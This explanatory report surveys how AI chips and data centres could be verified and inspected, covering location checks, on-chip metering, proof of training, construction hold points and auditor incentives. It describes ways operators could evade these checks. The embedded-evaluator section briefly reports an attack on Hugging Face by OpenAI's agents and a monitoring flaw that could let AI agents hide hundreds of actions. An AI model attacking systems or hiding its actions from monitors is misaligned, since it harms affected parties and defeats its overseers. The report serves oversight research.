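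Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider hidden sites the weakest point in any agreement. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually pick out its large cooling plant. At 1,000 accelerators, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred accelerators fit in a 12-metre container. The estimate that satellites can detect sites down to 10,000 accelerators comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could completely rule out even a site with 100,000 accelerators if its owner tried to hide it.

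### Locating a chip by signal delay

*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, by the AI news site Transformer, describes a check that uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. The chip signs a new random number each time, as in a buyer's check on delivery, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

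Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip's signed reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. If winding cables, routers and signing used up 6 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. But the server can't safely subtract those 6 milliseconds, because the owner may have found a quicker route.

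An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer than the speed of light allows. Radio signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

Timing a chip's reply to a server often locates the chip precisely enough to enforce an export rule. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre or 13 by radio. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in Hainan or on the mainland beyond it. Taiwan is harder because the Chinese coast is less than 200 kilometres from Taipei. A server in Taipei would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland.

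Using more servers narrows the area where a chip could be, but not to a single building. If two servers 1,800 kilometres apart each get a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere in an area about 200 kilometres wide and 870 long. Moving a chip 100 metres changes the round-trip time by one microsecond, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in network delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles. That is not accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in central Singapore or in Johor Bahru, across the border in Malaysia.

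The method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method's main weakness is that it locates the chip's secret key, which may not be on the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer the servers from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in China. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a leading state from extracting the key from chips it owns.

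### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers want location checks mainly because of smuggling. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch and accepted some existing business practices as security measures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a congressional press release, says it requires location verification.

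By November the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported from unnamed sources that the last lawmaker with a say had agreed to include it in the final text. The Act was not yet law because Congress had not passed the bill. According to Eastland, the Act would tell the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The choice matters because an exporter might be able to satisfy the second option with stock counts, without any signal from the chip.

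Nvidia already offers software called Fleet Intelligence, which customers install themselves. It estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays, but Nvidia does not automatically receive the location from every customer (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

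Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that the software covers about 100,000 chips, roughly half a per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. A smuggler is unlikely to install it, and a customer could presumably switch it off. But Nvidia knows what it sold, so missing reports would still help it decide which sites to visit. According to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA*, Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which makes the software considerably more useful.

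### Attestation and the limits of confidential computing

A buyer can use attestation to check a chip's firmware on delivery. A regulator would also want the chip to report on the job it is running. The closest existing technology is confidential computing, which keeps a customer's program and data in a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. The chip's signed report then also includes a hash of what is running in that area.

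In principle, a developer could use this to show that it had run an agreed safety test on a particular model, without handing over the weights. A regulator could also compare the tested model's hash with the deployed model's hash.

However, companies designed confidential computing for cloud customers who want to keep data secret from the cloud company's software and administrators, but rely on the company not to tamper with the machines. The threat model, or list of attacks a product should resist, therefore generally excludes sophisticated physical attacks. When a regulator checks a data centre, the party that might cheat is the owner, who has plenty of time to open the servers. Researchers have broken confidential computing protections in processors from several manufacturers.

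The features are also limited in scale. Ansari, citing a 2025 paper, says confidential computing on accelerators did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips. Nvidia now advertises it for whole racks of its Vera Rubin chips, but a large training run uses many racks.

Ansari argues that defences need not be perfect if they suit the opponent. A company avoiding a licence fee will mostly try to alter firmware or disguise its jobs, and existing techniques can in principle stop it. A state laboratory could defeat the defences on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical. A state would do more damage by corrupting the chip's design or the factory that makes it. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

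### Counting operations inside the chip

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators have to rely on the developer's own figure. With on-chip metering, the chip would count its operations and sign the total. It could also stop after using up an allowance and resume only when the regulator renewed the allowance.

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest uses counters already in Nvidia's H100, but engineers added them to find faults, and an owner who controlled the firmware might be able to change the total. The second spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, they would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, although Ansari suspects that circuits hardened against attack would have to be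 larger. The third puts the counter in a separate guard processor. No functional prototype of on-chip metering exists. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have the feature.

The total number of operations on each chip does not show which model they went into. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of the language model BLOOM, which took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, BLOOM's developers could have presented the work as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

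### Re-running part of a training run

Metering shows how much a chip computed, while proof of training is meant to show what it computed. The version that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 works roughly like this:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data it has used since the previous one.
2. The operator gives the verifier a hash of each snapshot, which prevents later changes without revealing the weights.
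3. The verifier picks some of the segments between snapshots at random.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats those segments and compares the results with the next snapshots.

The trusted cluster could give the verifier only a yes or no, so the operator's secrets would not have to leave the cluster. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the operator has falsified 50 of them. A random sample of 60 segments has a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one. That sample is only 6 per cent of the run, but if the run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need 54 days to check it.

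The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a match, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A cheater may try to hide false work within the permitted difference. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool the test as an open problem, and Ansari reports that current schemes have no proof of security. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order", because it would hold some of the most sensitive information a government has.

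A successful re-run shows that the declared work happened, but the operator may have done other work as well. Verifiers would therefore add up chip-hours and check whether the unexplained ones are enough for a violation. Over 90 days, 10,000 accelerators provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If 5 per cent remain unexplained and each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second, the unexplained hours are enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations.

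Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed treaty limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The data centre in this example could prove compliance with a limit of 10^25 but not with one of 10^24. Seven such data centres working together could exceed 10^25 even if none left more than 5 per cent unexplained.

### Measuring power and network traffic

The verifier also needs an estimate of total chip-hours that is independent of the operator's records. Baker and colleagues suggest placing power meters and other sensors around the chips. If the declared jobs should have used 8 megawatts and the meter shows 10, the operator would need to explain the difference. They also propose network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared job. Some versions of the sensors and taps could work with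 existing chips, but the methods for analysing their data are unfinished.

Identifying a job from these measurements alone is much harder. Ansari reports that software trained on data from a research supercomputer recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software was wrong 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of job, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart point out that a state could tolerate training a model 20 per cent more slowly to make the training look like ordinary use. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the chips' power use, then comparing later measurements with that record.

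A regulator could instead make it difficult to use chips for forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of about 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still run a model that answers text questions, but it could not easily exchange updates with other groups, as training a large model requires. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

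Ansari doubts that this would work for long, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, was trained on computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At one byte per weight, that takes about 35 megabits per second, which many home connections provide. At 1 megabit per second, each exchange would take 22 hours. A strict limit could therefore still slow such training, but it would also hamper legitimate work with images and video.

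### A guard processor beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would combine several of these methods. In a design by James Petrie and colleagues, all of the accelerator's instructions and data pass through a secure guard processor inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The guard can count operations, record hashes of the training data, limit which other chips the accelerator communicates with, or require a licence that several governments have to approve. If someone opens the enclosure, the guard erases its keys and may permanently disable the chip.

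An authority could change the rules later by updating the guard's software, which is useful when nobody yet knows which rules will be needed. But every party has to believe that the guard gives no one else hidden access. Petrie and colleagues recommend published designs for this reason, though a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Ansari adds that nobody has built the device, tested it against physical attack, or measured how much it would slow the accelerator.

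### Where the surveys disagree

| Method | Ansari | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Needs engineering but no new research | Under a year |
| Signal delay | Needs engineering; strong tamper resistance needs research | 2 to 4 years |
| Identifying jobs from measurements | Usable with cooperative operators; needs engineering for evasive ones | Difficult against a state unless inspectors also see code |
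| Network limits outside the chip | Needs engineering; long-term value doubtful | Promising with existing technology |
| FlexHEG beside the chip | Needs research; high physical security could take several years | Under 2 years to design and test one version, then about a year to make and fit |

The disagreements come partly from different assumptions about the opponent. Ansari gives job identification a fairly good rating because it works in ordinary cloud services, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume a government willing to spend billions on cheating. Neither set of ratings is based on tests of finished equipment, and Ansari notes that the taxonomy's ratings are one author's judgement of published work.

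Koopmanschap and Barten are the most optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about. They consider site monitoring combined with chip tracking technically sufficient, because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. Baker and colleagues think that states could still evade the technical checks. Both views may be right, since a switched-off chip can't break a rule, but cutting the power is little help to a regulator who wants the data centre to keep working. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which might well stop a state from accepting such inspections.

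Ansari also estimates that the most demanding methods would take at least six to eight years to develop and spread. Governments can still require chipmakers to add new features because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari thinks this advantage could weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

### The dispute over controls inside chips

Baker and colleagues argue that better checks could replace some bans on exports to whole countries, so American companies could sell more chips while the government still prevented military use. They also see a privacy benefit, because a secure device could confirm compliance without showing an inspector the model or its data. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Chip Security Act, wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to.

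Chip makers have been more sceptical. Eastland reports that, before Nvidia promoted its own software, it and other companies in an industry group described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that built-in off switches and secret access would give hackers a permanent weakness and damage trust in American technology. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected secret access in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed secret access, but the proposals alone had given a large customer a reason to buy from other suppliers.

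Others worry about what governments would do with the information. Ansari cites a warning by Girish Sastry and colleagues that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registers. Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield favour oversight of computing power but warn that intrusive versions of it could infringe civil liberties. Even the FlexHEG designers accept that countries might see fully automatic enforcement as violating their sovereignty.

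These objections are much stronger against devices that can stop a chip than against those that only report on it. A thief who stole the keys for location reports could send a regulator false locations, but one who stole the keys for an off switch could cut off AI services to hospitals, banks and laboratories at the same moment, and the owners might have to replace every chip with the flaw. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which reduces the risk of misuse by one government but does not remove the switch. A regulator that needs only location or usage reports would do better to leave the switch out, as the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act did.

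## Inspecting an AI data centre during construction and operation

Remote checks can show roughly where a chip is, but not whether the walls around it block stray signals or whether an extra cable leaves the building. Inspectors have to check these on site, and some features can be inspected properly only before construction ends.

An amendment to the Kentucky Department of Housing, Buildings and Construction's *New installations, general design, construction, and inspection criteria for boilers, pressure vessels* prohibits installers from painting or covering high-pressure steam pipes before inspection and requires the steel mill's markings to be legible. The inspector can also ask the owner to run a pressure test on the day of the visit.

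No government appears to inspect AI data centres from design to operation, but existing procedures suggest a plan with seven stages.

| Stage | Evidence to see | Test to run | Grounds for refusal | Hard or impossible to check later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Floor plans, cable routes, security plan for the building work | Trace every route out of the protected area | An undeclared route, or a hidden feature with no hold point | Nothing yet, but changes become expensive |
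| Construction hold points | Open walls and floors, logs of workers and deliveries | Measure shielding, count cables | Covered work or gaps in the logs | Shielding joints, buried cables and devices |
| Delivery of hardware | Seals, serial numbers, signed component lists | Read the firmware before first start | A mismatch or a broken seal | The firmware's original state |
| Commissioning | The finished site, running with dummy data | Cut power, attempt a theft, trigger alarms | Failure of any critical test | Anything that a disruptive test would reveal |
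| First operating inspection | Real staff, real jobs, the first weeks' records | Follow one job and one visitor through the records | Practice that differs from the approved plan | How the site worked at the start |
| Routine and unannounced visits | Seals, counters, repair records | Repeat some earlier tests | Refused entry, missing logs | Brief violations that left no trace |
| After a major change | Old and new plans and component lists | Repeat every test the change could affect | An unreported change | The site's state before the change |

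### Before the walls close

ICD 705, the American intelligence rules from which the SL5 draft borrows, requires a government accrediting official to approve the concept, the final design and a security plan for the building work before construction starts. Owners should involve this official before anyone draws up plans, orders materials or signs contracts, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). The Center also warns that manufacturers' claims about prefabricated rooms may be inaccurate. Claims about the factory-built modules used in many data centres could be inaccurate too.

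In an AI data centre, the design reviewer would mark on the plans every route out of the protected area, including ducts, cooling pipes and the data lines that outside contractors use to maintain the chillers.

Hold points matter for walls because plasterboard hides the work behind it. In one design suggested by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, builders weld steel mesh to the studs every six inches and then cover it with plasterboard. In another, radio-blocking foil can go between plywood and plasterboard. Once the board is up, an inspector can measure how much signal gets through, but can't see the welds or easily find a small device behind them. The inspector should therefore measure the shielding while a leak is still easy to repair, and again at the end, because electricians and plumbers may have drilled through it.

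Under the same rules, a site security manager periodically inspects the site throughout the construction project and reports violations to the accrediting official within three business days. The official can also require technicians to monitor workers who have no security clearance. In countries where the risk of technical spying is high, this monitoring starts when work begins on public areas next to the secure room.

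The new American embassy in Moscow is an example of what can go wrong. In the 1980s, American officials discovered that Soviet builders had put listening devices into its concrete structure. The builders had made much of that structure off site, away from American supervision. Work stopped in 1985. The United States eventually replaced the top two floors with four new ones, using its own workers and materials, and the building did not open until 2000.

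Watching every worker on an AI campus this closely would be impractical, since the ICD 705 rules were written mostly for rooms and offices. A regulator could require constant supervision for the weight enclaves and spot checks elsewhere. It would also have to send inspectors promptly, because builders who face long waits will be tempted to close walls before anyone has inspected them. Kentucky's amendment sets a limit of seven days from notification, unless the contractor and inspector agree on another date. If 10,000 chips at $27,000 each are already waiting and the owner writes them off over four years, a week's delay costs about $1.3 million.

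### Delivery, first start and commissioning

When servers arrive, the inspector can scan every serial number and open a few machines at random. The inspector has to check the firmware before the servers first connect to a network, because they may update themselves once connected. Malicious firmware could also change its own report once it is running. Guo and Tomlinson list baseboard management controllers as a threat to AI data centres. These controllers are small computers on the server board that let staff control a machine remotely, even when its main processor is off.

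The inspector would attach an external reader to the memory chips that hold the firmware in a sample of servers, and compare the contents with the manufacturer's published values. After each server starts, the inspector would compare the server's report of its firmware with the reading. A mismatch should put the whole delivery on hold, since other servers may have the same fault. If the operator has already started the machines, the inspector can check what they contain now but can't establish what ran earlier.

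Commissioning is the last good opportunity for disruptive tests, because few operators will let an inspector cut the power once a real training run is under way. The Uptime Institute, a company that rates data centres in four tiers, sends engineers to watch operators switch off equipment at a finished site and see whether the rest keeps running. An AI inspection could also test the limit on outbound data, time the guards' response, and try a shutdown through controls that don't depend on the servers' firmware. The operator would load a file of random numbers as large as the real weights. A team would then try to steal the file without warning the security staff, and nothing of value would leave if they succeeded.

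The first operating inspection should take place a few weeks after real work begins, because inspectors can't see how people behave in an empty building. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires a log of everything that an escorted visitor, such as a repair technician, does inside. An inspector could pick one repair and compare the door records, the escort's log and the server's own record of when somebody opened it, since staff who invent one record often forget to change the others.

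### Visits without warning

Unannounced visits are much better at finding long violations than short violations. If an operator attaches a forbidden cable for ten days, four visits a year on random days have about a one in ten chance of finding it, and even 52 visits would miss it about a quarter of the time. If the cable stays for six months, four visits have a 94 per cent chance of finding it.

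Seals make brief violations easier to find. If the inspector puts a numbered seal over each unused port, the operator has to break one to attach a cable, and it will still be broken at the next visit. The inspector should photograph a feature of each seal that is hard to copy, such as a random pattern of glitter, because otherwise the operator could replace a broken seal with a copy. Counters that record how much data has left the enclave also preserve evidence of brief violations until the next visit.

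The visit also has to begin quickly, since an operator can replace a computing job in minutes. American law makes it a crime to warn employers about workplace-safety inspections without permission. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that an employer can generally insist on a warrant, and the delay gives a dishonest operator time to hide violations. A licence could reduce this delay by requiring the operator to agree to entry in advance.

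A major change should trigger another inspection, such as a new outbound connection, a different type of accelerator, work on a shielded wall, or a new maintenance company. Software updates are too frequent for this and need a separate procedure. *ICS 705-2*, a companion standard to the intelligence rules in ICD 705, allows a facility that has lost its accreditation to regain it once under the original standards. The facility must have been without accreditation for less than a year and have remained under control at the Secret level, and an official must first review the updated documents and the inspection results. For an AI site, the regulator should also ask what happened during the gap, because one night of access may be enough for an intruder to compromise it.

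### What existing approvals examine

| Procedure | Who approves | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 705 | Government accrediting official | Walls, doors, alarms, stray signals, access | Whether the chips are genuine and what they compute |
| FedRAMP | A federal agency, after an outside assessment | Access controls, logs, known software flaws, response to attacks | Systems outside the declared boundary |
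| ISO/IEC 22237 | A private certification company | Building, power, cooling, cabling, physical security | Theft through the software |
| Uptime tiers | Uptime Institute | Whether the site keeps running when equipment fails | Most security against thieves |

ICD 705, the Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), comes closest to the first half of the plan. It sets uniform requirements so that agencies can use each other's rooms, a purpose similar to that of the boiler code's single stamp. A developer that rents halls from several landlords would benefit from an approval that works the same way.

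FedRAMP is more useful for the operating stages. In its traditional process, an accredited assessor reads a cloud provider's documents, interviews staff, scans the systems and tries to break in. The provider then scans for flaws every month and has a new assessment every year. But the assessor tests only the systems inside a boundary around the service the government will use. A developer could therefore hold a valid authorisation for its government chatbot while storing unreleased model weights in a training cluster that no assessor has examined.

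It helps to check exactly what a commercial certificate covers. The certifier BSI launched a data-centre mark in January 2026 with separate modules that customers can take in any order. BSI's *Mark of Trust launched to meet global surge for data centers* (2026) announces an early certificate for BK Gulf, a building contractor in the United Arab Emirates. BK Gulf's engineer says the certificate is not an accreditation of a single project, so it can't show that any particular building meets the standard. Similarly, some owners used Uptime's certificates for design documents to advertise buildings that Uptime had never tested. Those certificates now expire after two years.

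### How much an inspector may see

Inspectors often need evidence that a thief would also want. Cable plans show the weak points, and the training code may be worth more than the building. An inspector who visits several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident.

Arms-control inspectors use managed access, which lets the host hide secrets unrelated to the inspection. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Managed access would suit checks of cables and seals, because an inspector can count the fibres leaving a rack while a cloth covers the screen,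 but it is poorly suited to checks of computing jobs, because the same lines of code may contain both the secret and the possible violation.

A second option is to use inspectors with security clearances. Vetting can take many months and is designed to find people who might betray their government. A developer may worry more about an inspector who later joins a competitor, so the regulator would also need rules about inspectors' future employment.

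The third option is an evidence room, where the inspector reads records on the operator's computers and takes nothing away. The operator might leave out unfavourable records. To make this harder, the regulator could require the operator to hash each day's logs that same day, and let the inspector choose which days to check. The inspector could then confirm that nobody has changed those logs since they were hashed, but not that they were true when the operator wrote them.

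### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside specialists work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues, as a boiler inspector might, that testing the finished model comes too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

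OpenAI had already tried a version of the idea. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Somebody should repeat the examination that found the flaw, as with a repaired weld.

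The programmes announced since then differ considerably.

| Evaluator and company | Team and time | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Biological and chemical chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
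| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Approved models, documents and researchers | Findings for OpenAI and the public |
| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Public reporting planned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

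Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's team has company computers and office space but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. The same restriction on architecture could hinder a regulator's inspector, who would need to know the size of the weights to check a limit on outbound data. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as saying in September that the details were "still being worked out".

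OpenAI moved later and on tighter terms. Its September principles asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It named its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. This right may matter a great deal because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

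The restrictions on conversations are the most worrying. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could easily discourage workers from reporting a hidden cable or a falsified log. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for this work exist yet. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams.

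The embedded evaluators will mostly study models, monitoring and company practices. Their announced tasks do not include examining walls, cables or deliveries, so their work could complement a site inspection but not replace it.

### Does inspection reduce harm?

The best evidence on inspections comes from workplace safety in California, where the state randomly chose some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the state had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale, convert to about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and 8 to 40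 per cent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no evidence of lost jobs, lower sales or more business failures.

The comparison was not fully randomised. According to a review by the US Department of Labor, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the researchers didn't know the full list from which the state drew its sample. They therefore matched each inspected firm with another in the same industry and region, and compared changes between 1996 and 2006. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The review rates the causal evidence as moderate. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the difference.

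This is a good reason to think that inspectors can reduce ordinary hazards in a data centre, such as bad wiring or blocked exits. It is much weaker evidence that they can prevent the theft of model weights. The study counted injury claims, which injured workers have a reason to file, but a company may never learn that somebody copied its model. Better inspection might even raise the number of known thefts. Also, employers in California were not usually trying to hurt anyone, and a hazard such as an unguarded machine does not adapt to inspections, whereas a spy who learns that inspectors check the cables will target the staff instead.

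Because thefts are rare, it is also hard to measure whether inspection prevents them. Suppose 400 data centres are inspected and another 400 are not, and that inspection halves the yearly chance of theft from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The inspected group would average two thefts a year and the other group four. Even if the owners discovered every theft, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that the inspected group had at least as many as the other in a given year. A study of the sites that hold the most valuable models would be less reliable still, because there are far fewer than 800 of them.

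A regulator could learn more about whether inspections improve security from simulated thefts than from real ones. It could choose sites for inspection at random and, some months later, have a team attempt the same theft of dummy model weights at inspected and uninspected sites. If inspections raised the share of attempts that staff noticed from 40 to 70 per cent, about 40 sites in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply only to the kinds of theft the team tried, so the team would need to change its methods each year.

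## Choosing, paying and checking the inspectors

A better test method won't help much if the people who carry out site inspections, laboratory tests and audits work for someone who wants a favourable report. A regulator therefore has to decide who employs the inspectors, who chooses them for each site, who pays them and who checks their work.

### Four kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Main incentive | Source of expertise | Typical failure |
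|---|---|---|---|
| State employee | A salary that doesn't depend on the result | Government training, though specialists may earn more elsewhere | Too few visits, or inspectors who know much less than the firm |
| Insurer's inspector | The insurer pays if the equipment fails | Claims from many customers | Neglects harm that the policy doesn't cover |
| Private body hired by the inspected firm | Keeping the customer | Specialists who see many firms | Lenient reports, or checks too shallow to find fraud |
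| The firm's own staff, acting for the regulator | A duty to the regulator, but a career at the firm | Daily knowledge of the design | Pressure from managers, while the regulator loses its own expertise |

The boiler system uses all four arrangements. State and insurers' inspectors check installed vessels, while the manufacturer pays for the authorized inspector in its shop and has its own staff certify safety valves. So payment by the inspected firm does not by itself make an inspection unreliable. The authorized inspector holds a commission from the National Board, and losing it would hurt the inspector more than losing one customer.

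Insurers have the simplest reason to be strict. Suppose an inspection costs $200 and halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 million explosion. It saves the insurer $500 a year on average, so the insurer will inspect even if no law requires it. But if the policy pays out at most $100,000, the inspection saves only $50, less than it costs, although the explosion would be just as destructive. Good incentives also don't help when the necessary test doesn't exist, as Hartford found with the Grover boiler.

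### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on hired inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200, less than it cost to take the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

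Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
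- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

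Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 per cent, and auditors reported readings 50 to 70 per cent higher than under the old one.

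Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

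The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeated readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without assignment, auditors could still win customers by being lenient, and without an adequate fee they could not afford to take the measurements. Paying for accuracy may have helped further in the second year, though the evidence for this is not experimental. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because an auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them faced about 26,000 rupees in extra costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000.

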